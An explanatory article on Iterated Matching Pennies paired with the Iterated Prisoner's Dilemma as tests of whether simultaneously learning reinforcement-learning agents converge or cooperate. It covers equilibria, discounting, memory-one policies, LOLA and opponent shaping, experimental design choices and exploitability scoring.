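# Iterated Matching Pennies as a Test of Whether Reinforcement Learning Agents Settle into Stable or Cooperative Policies

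## The two games and the learners that play them

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then both reveal them. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Iterated Matching Pennies (IMP) repeats the game over many rounds, and the players can see past choices. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, use IMP to test whether two agents that learn at the same time ever settle into a stable way of playing. They often use it alongside the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD), in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any single round by defecting.

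The current form of the paired test comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), in which Foerster, Chen and colleagues ran the same learning rules on both games and reported the results side by side. The prisoner's dilemma tests whether agents learn to cooperate. In matching pennies, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the game can only test whether learning converges and to which policies. It is not obvious that convergence in a game of pure conflict is good evidence about stable cooperation in other games.

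### Matching pennies

In Bowling and Veloso's (2000) *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, player 1 takes a dollar from player 2 if their choices match and gives player 2 a dollar if they differ. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

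The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. The choice of which player is the matcher is arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues make player 1 the matcher in the body of their paper and the mismatcher in its appendix.

No fixed choice is safe. If player 2 is going to play heads, player 1 should play heads, but then player 2 should play tails, and so on. The players can avoid this cycle with mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Let p be the probability that player 1 plays heads and q the probability that player 2 does. Heads then earns player 1 an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 per round, and tails earns 1 − 2q. If q is 0.6, for example, heads earns 0.2 and tails loses 0.2, so player 1 should always play heads, and player 2 should then always play tails. The cycle stops only if player 1 has no reason to prefer either side, which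 requires 2q − 1 = 1 − 2q, or q = 1/2. The same calculation for player 2 gives p = 1/2.

Two fair coin-flippers therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) from which neither player can gain by changing alone. It is the only equilibrium in the single-round game. Player 1's average payoff for probabilities p and q is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so a player who flips a fair coin averages zero against any opponent.

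In equilibrium, each player's mix of heads and tails depends on the other player's payoffs. If player 1's payoff for two heads rises from 1 to 7 and player 2's payoffs stay the same, player 1 still plays heads half the time, but player 2 plays heads only one time in five. In the original game, player 1 earns zero on average against an opponent who flips a fair coin, whatever mix it plays. A learning agent in that position therefore has no incentive in its own reward to move towards one half. One half is player 1's equilibrium choice only because the opponent could exploit any other mix.

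### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. In the games that learning agents play, silence becomes "cooperate" (C) and confession "defect" (D). Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
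|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant, because it earns player 1 one point more whatever player 2 does. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for player 2. Two players who follow this reasoning get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round.

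The exact payoffs vary from paper to paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) defines the game by the order of four payoffs: the temptation to defect alone beats the reward for mutual cooperation, which beats the punishment for mutual defection, which beats the payoff for cooperating alone. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the most common values in the literature, while those used here are 0, −1, −2 and −3. No change of scale turns one set into the other, because only the second set has equal steps between payoffs. Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare papers with different payoffs, and the share of rounds in which agents cooperate is a better one.

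The dilemma was used to study learning from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium in games of this kind, and in 1950 they had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. In response, John Nash pointed out that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single one.

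### Repetition, discounting and memory

Repetition matters in the dilemma because a player can respond in later rounds to an opponent's defection. The strength of that threat depends on how much the players care about later rounds, which the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures. A reward one round ahead counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two rounds ahead γ² times as much, and so on. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards weighted this way. Nash noted that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. A γ of 0.96 corresponds to a 4% chance of stopping and an average game of 25 rounds.

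A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs above, always cooperating against this player earns −1 in every round, while always defecting earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one. At γ = 0.96, the discounted totals are −25 for cooperating and −48 for defecting, so cooperating is better. At γ = 0.4, they are about −1.67 and −1.33, so defecting is better. The totals are equal at γ = 1/2.

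Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 for the dilemma, because cooperation needs a long horizon, and to 0.9 for matching pennies, because they found learning more stable with a lower value. The original paired test therefore ran its two games under different conditions. A reward ten rounds away kept about two thirds of its weight in the dilemma and about one third in matching pennies.

Most of this literature gives agents a memory-one policy, which depends only on the previous round. Each player has two actions, so the previous round has four possible outcomes, and a policy consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move written first. Always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The restriction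 to memory-one policies is less limiting than it may seem. Foerster and colleagues justify it with a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson, which showed that a player with a good memory-one policy can in effect force the whole game to be played as a memory-one game.

In matching pennies the five numbers are probabilities of heads, and the equilibrium policy is 0.5 in all five places. Tit-for-tat's numbers, which can sustain cooperation in the other game, here describe a player who opens with heads and then copies the opponent's last coin. If that player is the matcher, an opponent who starts with tails and then alternates wins every round, which makes tit-for-tat about as bad as a policy can be in this game.

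### How the agents learn

Most of the agents in this test learn by policy gradient. The gradient of the return is a list of slopes, one for each number in the policy. Each slope is how fast the return would rise if that number increased slightly. A policy-gradient learner computes or estimates these slopes, moves each number a small step in the direction that increases the return, and repeats.

In this example of matching pennies, player 1 starts at p = 0.5 and player 2 at q = 0.6. The slope of player 1's payoff with respect to p is 2(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here, so a step size of 0.1 moves player 1 to p = 0.54. Player 2's slope is −2(2p − 1), which is zero when p is 0.5, so q stays at 0.6. In the next step, player 1 moves to p = 0.58, and player 2 drops to q = 0.584 because player 1 was already favouring heads at p = 0.54.

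Both players in this example are naive learners. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the opponent's policy as fixed. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that make up the two policies, V₁ for player 1's return and δ for the step size, and player 1's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

with θ₂ held at its current value. The assumption is false whenever the opponent is learning too. Player 1 moved towards heads as if player 2 would stay at 0.6, and that very move gave player 2 a reason to leave. In matching pennies such a pair tends to circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it.

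Larger agents, such as language models, can also be naive learners. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on both games and used the same term for agents that treat the other player as a stationary part of the environment. Their naive learners read a description of the game and the previous round's moves, choose an action by outputting a word token, and update after each episode of 20 rounds with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method.

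The slopes can be calculated exactly or estimated from play. Two memory-one policies, the payoffs and the discount factor fully determine the expected return, so a program can write the return as a formula in ten probabilities and differentiate it to get an exact gradient. This assumes that the learner knows the opponent's policy in full, which few real agents would. For a sampled gradient, the agents play, and the learner raises the probability of actions that came before high returns and lowers the others. Sampling works where no formula exists, but it is noisy. Against an opponent who plays heads 60% of the time, a sample of ten rounds fails to show a majority of heads about 37% of the time, and the learner then gets no push towards heads, or a push the wrong way. In 4,000 rounds, the observed share of heads would nearly always fall between 58% and 62%. Foerster and colleagues used both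 methods, with batches of 4,000 for the sampled one.

In self-play, a learner plays a second agent that has the same learning rule but its own policy and starting point, as when two naive learners meet. In cross-play, it plays a different kind of learner, as when a naive learner meets one that anticipates its updates. Foerster and colleagues used cross-play in a round-robin tournament, where each pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. A learner that settles into a stable policy in self-play may not do so, or score well, against other learners.

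In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to invent its own learning rule. In self-play, they credited both copies with the average of the two returns. This rewards rules that lead to cooperation in the dilemma. But in matching pennies the two copies' payoffs cancel, so the average is zero whatever they learn, and self-play contributed nothing to the training.

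### Where the paired test comes from

Machines have played matching pennies since the 1950s. Claude Shannon described a "mind-reading" machine in a 1953 Bell Laboratories memorandum. *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines* discusses this machine and a rival by D. W. Hagelbarger. Hagelbarger's account, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), describes a relay machine that played the game against people and other machines. It presents the machine as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment.

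The mathematical study of gradient learners in such games owes most to *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* by Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000). They analysed two-player, two-action games in which each player follows the gradient of its expected payoff. These players are simpler than memory-one agents because each has no memory and only a single probability to adjust. Each player knows both payoff tables and sees the probability its opponent last used, though they note that a sampled version is possible if only the opponent's moves are visible. They proved that the two strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or, if they never converge, that the average payoffs still approach those of an equilibrium. Matching pennies, which the paper does not mention by name, is a clear example of the case where the strategies keep moving. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning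 Algorithms* (2014) traces a line of later gradient learners back to this work.

Chang and Kaelbling (2001) tested one learner on both games before Foerster and colleagues did. Their learner, described in *Playing is believing*, models how its opponent learns and tries to exploit it. They tested it on matching pennies, the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, but they gave detailed results only for matching pennies and were interested in winning.

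Foerster and colleagues added the comparison in September 2017. Their paper introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a rule that adds a term for the opponent's next learning step to the naive gradient. They trained pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA learners 50 times on each game, with exact and with sampled gradients, and reported in one table how often each pair ended at tit-for-tat in the dilemma and at the equilibrium in matching pennies. LOLA did far better on both. The two columns measure different things, a kind of cooperation in the dilemma and good randomising in matching pennies, though a reader could easily take them as evidence of a single ability.

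Researchers have continued to use the two games together. Garcia Segura and colleagues did so in 2025, and Lee and colleagues in November 2026. Both groups also used other two-action games, such as Chicken and Stag Hunt.

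## What each game can and cannot detect

Repeated matching pennies has the same single equilibrium as one round of the game, in which both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from permanent defection to full cooperation. Matching pennies can therefore test whether a learner settles into the one equilibrium, while the Prisoner's Dilemma can test whether it learns to cooperate.

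### Why repetition adds no equilibrium to matching pennies

A player that flips a fair coin every round averages zero in the repeated game, however much its opponent remembers. In equilibrium, neither player can earn less than zero, because it could do better by switching to coin flips. The two returns add up to zero, so both must be zero.

Suppose player 2 favours one side in a situation that comes up in play, such as the round after two heads. Player 1 can play the winning side in that situation and flip a fair coin in every other. The situation still comes up after player 1 switches, because player 2's policy has not changed and coin flips can produce any sequence of player 1's moves. Player 1 averages zero in the coin-flipping rounds and more than zero in the rest, so its return rises above zero and the original pair of policies was not an equilibrium.

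Both players must therefore play heads with probability one half in every situation their play can reach. This includes the first round. All four outcomes of that round are then possible, so it also includes the four situations that a memory-one policy distinguishes in later rounds, and all five of the policy's probabilities must equal one half. The same argument, applied round by round, covers players with longer memories, and it holds for any discount factor above zero.

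The gain from exploiting a small error can be slight. Suppose player 2 plays heads 60% of the time after a round in which both players played heads, and 50% of the time otherwise. Player 1, the matcher, responds by always playing heads after such a round and flipping a coin otherwise. In the long run, both players play heads in about 38% of rounds, and player 1 earns an average of 0.2 in each round that follows one of these, or about 0.077 per round overall.

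*Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) proves the same uniqueness result for memory-one players who care about their long-run average payoff instead of a discounted one. The result covers every two-action zero-sum game in which neither player has a dominant action. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves a more general result for games with a fixed number of rounds. If every single-round equilibrium gives each player only its minmax payoff, then in any equilibrium of the repeated game the players must play a single-round equilibrium in every round that comes up. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

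The Prisoner's Dilemma also meets that condition, since mutual defection pays −2 and a player can always secure −2 by defecting. So if the dilemma has a fixed last round, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium. The proof relies on the last point at which the players depart from a single-round equilibrium, and a game with no last round may have no such point. In that game, a player who defects for a gain now can lose more later, because continued cooperation was worth more than −2. In matching pennies, no equilibrium is ever worth more than zero to either player, so neither has anything to lose later.

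An extended version of matching pennies by Hubáček and colleagues shows that a game whose single-round equilibrium requires randomising can have other equilibria when it is repeated. They add two actions, "cooperate" and "punish". Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and a punisher can hold the other player to −3. In a single round, the only equilibrium is still to flip a coin between heads and tails, which gives each player an average of zero. In the repeated game, the players can also cooperate until the last round and flip coins only then, because each would punish the other for deviating earlier. Ordinary matching pennies has no outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium, so the threat of punishment cannot sustain cooperation there.

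The equilibrium of the ordinary game also requires fresh randomness in every round. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if the players have far fewer random bits than there are rounds, there isn't even an approximate equilibrium. A player who alternates between heads and tails plays heads half the time but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern, so an overall share of heads near one half is weak evidence that a learner has found the equilibrium.

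### Why the dilemma has so many

Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor. Against an opponent who always defects, a player scores 1 point less in each round they cooperate, and cooperating doesn't change the opponent's later moves.

Tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues use, a player's payoff in any round is −1, plus 1 if it defects, minus 2 if its opponent defects. Against tit-for-tat, a defection therefore gains 1 now and costs 2 in the next round, whatever else the player does. Discounted to the round of the defection, the net effect is

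1 − 2γ

This is zero or negative when γ is at least 1/2, so the threshold for permanent defection also applies to every other pattern of defections. When γ is below 1/2, every defection raises the defector's return.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026) finds in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that, with the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worth 7.5 in total and defecting permanently is worth 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 7.8. A grim trigger player, who cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, punishes defection more heavily, so a γ of 1/2 is enough. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, the two thresholds are equal.

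These are a few of infinitely many equilibria. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, describes the payoffs that equilibria can produce. Take any pair of average payoffs that the players could obtain by mixing the four outcomes, and that gives each player more than its minmax payoff. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium yields that pair. (The exact version assumes that the players can see a shared random signal. Without one, an equilibrium comes as close as desired.)

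In this dilemma, the minmax payoff is −2. Some equilibria give both players −1. In others, player 1 gets nearly −0.5 while player 2 gets barely more than −2, roughly as if player 2 always cooperated and player 1 defected every other round. As Garrido-Merchán points out, readers learn almost nothing from a report that two agents reached an equilibrium of this game. They need to know which equilibrium the agents reached.

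He also argues that the answer depends on more than the learning rule. An agent without memory cannot retaliate, so a pair of such agents can sustain only mutual defection. An experiment that finds defection at a γ of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 may only have measured the threshold. Matching pennies avoids this difficulty because neither memory nor patience changes its equilibrium, though both may affect whether a learner reaches it.

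In the dilemma, equilibrium also does not determine all five of a policy's numbers. Two tit-for-tat players, with policy (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), cooperate in every round, and so do two grim trigger players, with policy (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The two policies differ only after a player has defected alone, which never happens when either policy plays against itself. In matching pennies, all four outcomes keep occurring, and equilibrium determines every number.

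### Finding an equilibrium and staying there

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player's own reward helps keep it at a cooperative equilibrium, because each defection against a patient tit-for-tat player lowers its return. Matching pennies gives a player no such incentive to stay at the equilibrium.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss how fragile randomised play is for players who choose the best action given their beliefs about the opponent. Such players randomise only if they value heads and tails exactly equally. The paper describes an earlier impossibility result in which small random changes to the payoffs make an exact tie vanishingly unlikely, so the players stop randomising and fail to converge to an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with an idealised construction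 that can make the values tie exactly. Policy-gradient learners adjust their probabilities gradually, so they can play heads with probability one half without an exact tie in their beliefs. They still have to stay near that probability, though their own reward does not favour it.

Iterated Matching Pennies (IMP) tests whether a learning rule can find and stay at the game's only equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, while the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tests which of many equilibria the rule reaches. Cooperation has no meaning in IMP because even players who agreed to take turns winning would each average zero. Passing the test can therefore show only that a policy is stable.

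### The four joint results

Two agents with the same learning rule may or may not settle at the equilibrium of IMP, and they may cooperate or defect in the IPD, so there are four possible joint results.

| | Cooperates in the IPD | Defects in the IPD |
|---|---|---|
| **Settles at one half in IMP** | The rule can hold a random equilibrium and can also reach a good one among many | The rule stabilises play but does not find or sustain reciprocity |
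| **Does not settle at one half in IMP** | The rule may value joint reward directly, or may reach only deterministic policies | The rule may be failing to account for the opponent's learning, or the settings may be poor |

Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents mostly settled in IMP and cooperated in the IPD, while naive learners mostly did neither. Neither result identifies a single cause, because a learning rule could settle in IMP for one reason and cooperate in the IPD for another, and a badly chosen step size could prevent both.

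The top-right result matters most for deciding what IMP can show about cooperation. A program that calculated the single-round equilibrium of whatever game it faced and played it forever would pass IMP perfectly and defect in every round of the IPD. AWESOME, an algorithm by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, comes close to this. According to *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, every copy of AWESOME starts with the same single-round equilibrium and plays its part as long as the opponent seems to do the same. Two copies should therefore settle on coin-flipping in IMP and on defection in the IPD.

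*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi et al., 2024) notes that in competitive games, agents can learn equilibrium policies by repeatedly best-responding to suitable mixtures of past opponents. In games that are not zero-sum, many equilibria are also among the worst outcomes for the players as a group, so a method that reliably finds an equilibrium may reliably find a bad one. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), for example, agents that naively best-respond to each other end up defecting unconditionally.

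### What the pairing catches

The main argument for adding IMP to the IPD is that agents can cooperate for reasons that have little to do with handling an opponent. Suppose each agent follows the gradient of its own return plus w times the other agent's return. In the IPD, a defection raises the defector's return by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 2, so it changes this combined score by 1 − 2w. With w at 0.75, both agents learn to cooperate unconditionally. In IMP, the other agent's return is the negative of one's own, so the combined score is a quarter of the agent's own return. The agents behave like naive learners with a smaller step size, so they also circle the equilibrium.

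The extreme case is w = 1, where each agent maximises the agents' total payoff. In IMP that total never changes, so the agents never move from their starting policies. A test that checks only whether the policies have stopped changing would pass them. IMP detects this rule only if passing requires all five probabilities to be close to one half.

The concern that an agent will learn to cooperate unconditionally is realistic. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that rewarding one of two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the sum of both payoffs moved the equilibrium to an outcome in which that agent cooperates and its opponent defects. Playing the trained policy against an opponent that always defects would expose unconditional cooperation more directly than Iterated Matching Pennies, without requiring a second game.

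IMP is better suited than the IPD to finding learning rules that can reach only deterministic policies. Permanent defection, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are all deterministic, so a rule that cannot learn to randomise may still do well in the IPD. One example is a Q-learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value. As Garrido-Merchán notes, such a learner cannot represent a random equilibrium. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows an agent's deterministic policy can win every round. This is a real limitation of the rule, but it is hardly evidence against any cooperation the rule achieves in the IPD, where an agent can cooperate without randomising.

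### Two games are a small sample

A learning rule might do well on these two games and badly on most others. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, by Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, found in a survey written in 2008 that most experiments in the field were small and served to promote a new algorithm. Of the eight papers it compared, one tested two algorithms on a single game in a single run, and another used two games with one run each. A much larger one, from 2004, drew 100 games from each of 13 families and ran each game ten times.

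In a much larger comparison by Zawadzki and colleagues, plain Q-learning earned more than many newer and more complicated algorithms, which is a good reason to distrust rankings from a handful of games. Foerster and colleagues ran training 50 times per setting, which reduces the risk that a result is luck but does not add games to the sample.

Each of the two games has only one equilibrium in a single round, so neither tests how learners choose between several equilibria that are available without memory or threats. Garcia Segura and colleagues added two games that do.

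In Chicken, each player either swerves or goes straight. Going straight earns a high score against a player who swerves, but the result is disastrous for both players if neither swerves. The game has two deterministic equilibria, in each of which one player swerves and the other goes straight. Every pair of naive learners that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained settled at one of the two. Naive learners can therefore settle when a game has a stable deterministic equilibrium, and their trouble in IMP does not show that they are unstable in general. A stable result can also be very unequal. In each run, the player who went straight got about 3 points per round and the one who swerved got about 1, although each player averaged 2 over the ten runs.

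In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag get the highest payoff, but a player who hunts stag alone does badly. Hunting hare pays less but is safe. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium of a single round, so neither player has to retaliate to sustain it. Even so, 90% of Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive pairs ended with both players hunting hare, which paid about 1 point per round instead of about 4.

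A worked example from Garrido-Merchán suggests why. Two agents each choose among three actions and always receive the same payoff. They each get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They each get −20 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second, and 0 for any mismatch involving the third. Early in training, each agent's partner still acts at random, so the first action averages −3.3 and the third averages 1.3. Learners that follow these averages settle on the third action and get 4 when they could have had 10.

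Stag Hunt helps explain a failure to cooperate. If a rule defects in the IPD and hunts stag, it can coordinate when nobody is tempted to cheat, but it probably lacks a way to deter cheating. A rule that defects in the IPD and hunts hare has trouble coordinating even without that temptation.

These games widen the range of incentives, but all four still have only two actions, one of which often has an obvious label such as "cooperate". Khan and colleagues object that cooperation outside such games usually takes a sequence of actions, none of them clearly cooperative on its own. They instead use grid-world versions of the IPD and IMP, where agents have to move around to play. But a larger environment is not necessarily a better test, because they also found that simple strategies were enough to influence opponents in the Coin Game, the grid world that Foerster and colleagues had used as their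 harder version of the dilemma.

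## Setting up the repeated game and scoring a pair of policies

Experiments on iterated matching pennies (IMP) differ between papers. An experimenter has to choose the payoffs, how much the players remember, how long they play, how they discount later rounds, how to represent and initialize their policies, how to compute gradients, and how many times to run the experiment. Some of these choices can determine whether a pair of learners appears to settle.

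Every such experiment has two time scales. During an episode, which some papers call a match, both policies stay fixed over many rounds. Between episodes, the learners update their policies. A return describes one fixed pair of policies over an episode, while convergence concerns how the policies change from one update to the next.

### Payoffs, seats and memory

Doubling the payoffs of matching pennies doesn't change the equilibrium, but it doubles every gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the step size. This matters when an experimenter reuses a step size from one game in another. In one of their comparison methods, Lee and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the step sizes by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, which is 5 in their version of the dilemma and 2 in matching pennies.

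Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies gives the two players different roles. Copying the opponent's last coin works well for the matcher against someone who tends to repeat choices, but makes the mismatcher lose at the same rate. A score from only one role can therefore overstate how well a learner plays. Lee and colleagues train a separate rule for each role and average every score over the two.

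The next choice is how many past rounds, K, a policy can remember. The policy needs a probability for each of the 4^K possible recent histories, plus some for the opening rounds, for a total of 5 numbers when K is one, 21 when K is two and 85 when K is three. A longer memory also allows longer patterns. For example, a player needs two rounds of memory to cycle through heads, heads, tails, tails. An opponent who also remembers two rounds can win every round once the pattern is clear, but an opponent who remembers only one cannot, because heads follows heads only half the time. A test for predictable play therefore needs an opponent with at least as much memory as the policy under test.

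Some of the agents in Lee and colleagues' tournament are recurrent networks, which can use the whole history of play. When a competing method required access to such an opponent's policy, Lee and colleagues gave it a memory-one approximation of the network. This keeps the calculations simple, but the approximation loses any pattern that depends on more than the previous round.

### Horizon and discount factor

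The repeated game is simplest to analyse with no last round and with discounting to keep the total return finite, but real play has to stop. In the tournament of Lee and colleagues, the naive learners follow the gradient of the infinite discounted return at γ = 0.96, but the score is the plain average over matches of 20 rounds. At γ = 0.96, about 44% of the weight in the infinite return falls after round 20, compared with about 12% at γ = 0.9.

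If the last round is fixed, no equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma includes cooperation. This problem mostly does not arise for memory-one agents, because a policy that depends only on the previous round cannot cooperate for 19 rounds and then defect in the twentieth.

Foerster and colleagues do not explain why learning on IMP was more stable with a discount factor γ of 0.9 than with 0.96. Slower learning may be part of the reason. Their learners follow the gradient of the total return, which is 1/(1 − γ) times the return per round, or 25 times at γ = 0.96 and 10 times at γ = 0.9. With the same step size, a learner's updates at 0.9 are therefore roughly 40% as large as at 0.96.

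Later papers used other settings. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, kept the discount factor at 0.96 in both games but cut the naive learner's step size from 1 in the dilemma to 0.1 in matching pennies. (Their method, M-FOS, learns to choose the policy for each new episode so as to steer the opponent over many updates.) Lee and colleagues also used 0.96 in both games, but their tournament's naive learner has a step size of 1 in both. Its step size in IMP is therefore ten times that of Lu and colleagues' naive learner, although both papers use the same name.

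### Log-odds, starting points and repeated runs

A learner that adjusts probabilities directly can step below 0 or above 1. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both store a number z for each situation and convert it to a probability of heads:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number z is the log-odds of heads, often called a logit. It can take any value, and z = 0 gives a fair coin. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and the gradient with respect to z is scaled by the same factor, so a gradient step changes p in proportion to the square of p(1 − p). For the same slope in p, a learner at p = 0.99 therefore moves more than 600 times as slowly as one at p = 0.5. Near-deterministic policies can look as though they have converged when they are still moving very slowly.

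Both groups draw the starting values of z from a standard normal distribution. About two thirds of the starting probabilities then lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and 31% lie within 0.1 of one half before any learning. A learning rule that barely changes the probabilities would therefore get some credit for where they started. Starting both players at exactly one half would be worse, because every gradient is zero there. Two naive learners with exact gradients would stay at the equilibrium and pass the test without learning anything.

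Exact gradients remove sampling noise, so a pair of policies that settles should stop changing. With sampled gradients, the policies keep fluctuating after they settle, and the experimenter has to decide how much fluctuation to allow. Learners can also have different information. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the naive learner is given its opponent's whole policy after each match, while their own rule is given only the record of play and its own payoffs.

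The last choice is the number of runs. Foerster and colleagues used 50, and Lu and colleagues used 10. If all 10 runs settle, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at the 95% confidence level). If all 50 settle, it could be as high as about 6%. Playing many matches with one trained agent is no substitute for training several. Lee and colleagues trained their rule from five random seeds and, for every pairing of seeds, played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches each. They based their margins of error on the variation between seeds.

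### The exact return of two memory-one policies

For memory-one players, a short formula gives the expected return without any play. Write the four outcomes of a round as HH, HT, TH and TT, with player 1's choice first. Let x₀ be the probability that player 1 opens with heads, and let x₁ to x₄ be its probabilities of heads after each of the four outcomes, in that order. Let y₀ to y₄ be the same for player 2. The players choose independently, so the chances of the four outcomes in the first round are

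p₀ = (x₀y₀, x₀(1 − y₀), (1 − x₀)y₀, (1 − x₀)(1 − y₀))

The same products give the probability of each next outcome after any given one. After HH, for example, the probabilities are x₁y₁, x₁(1 − y₁), (1 − x₁)y₁ and (1 − x₁)(1 − y₁). Stacking the four rows, one for each previous outcome, gives the transition matrix P, in which each row sums to one.

Multiplying by P moves the probabilities one round ahead, so the chances of the four outcomes t rounds after the first are p₀ᵀPᵗ, where the raised T means that p₀ is written as a row. Let r be the list of player 1's payoffs, which is (1, −1, −1, 1) if it is the matcher. Its expected payoff in that round is p₀ᵀPᵗr, and its discounted total is

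V₁ = p₀ᵀ(I + γP + γ²P² + …)r

where I is the identity matrix. The sum in brackets is a geometric series. Multiplying it by (I − γP) cancels everything except I, so the sum equals the inverse of (I − γP). It is finite because γ is below one and the entries of P are probabilities. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives the normalised return, which reads as reward per round:

R₁ = (1 − γ) p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹r

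In matching pennies, player 2's return is −R₁. For the prisoner's dilemma, heads means "cooperate" and r becomes (−1, −3, 0, −2). A program differentiates the return formula to get exact gradients.

This formula has a sign error in the appendix of Foerster and colleagues. The third column of their matrix has (x − 1)y, which would give negative probabilities, instead of (1 − x)y. Foerster and colleagues also list player 1's move first for both players, whereas Lee and colleagues list each agent's own move first. Converting player 2's policy from one convention to the other requires swapping its probabilities for HT and TH.

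### Exploitability

The formula also leads to the most useful score for a single policy, its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it above the value of the game. Matching pennies has a value of zero, so exploitability is the best response's return. It is 0 for a player who flips a fair coin and 1 for a player whose every move the opponent can predict.

The best response is easy to find if the policy under test stays fixed. Garrido-Merchán explains that an agent can treat the other player as part of its environment if that player is frozen, but not if it is learning. Against a frozen memory-one policy, the responder has a one-player problem with five situations, and at least one best response always makes the same move in a given situation. There are only 2⁵ = 32 policies of this kind, so a program can calculate each one's return with the formula and keep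 the highest. A longer memory would not help the responder, because the frozen player's next move depends only on the last round.

Suppose player 2 opens with a fair coin flip and then repeats its last choice with probability 0.8. Overall, it plays heads half the time, which is the equilibrium share. Player 1, the matcher, copies player 2's previous choice. After the first round, player 1 wins 80% of rounds and loses 20%, so its average payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per round. Its average payoff in the first round is zero.

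Every entry of Pr in the formula is 0.6, because player 1's expected reward in the next round is the same after any outcome. The discounted total is therefore 0.6(γ + γ² + …), which is 5.4 at γ = 0.9, and the normalised return is 0.54. At γ = 0.96 it would be 0.576, and the plain average over 20 rounds would be 0.57.

A player who plays heads 60% of the time in every situation has a visible bias but an exploitability of only 0.2, because the opponent's best response is to play heads every time, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%. The repeater is nearly three times as exploitable, although this can't be detected from how often it plays heads.

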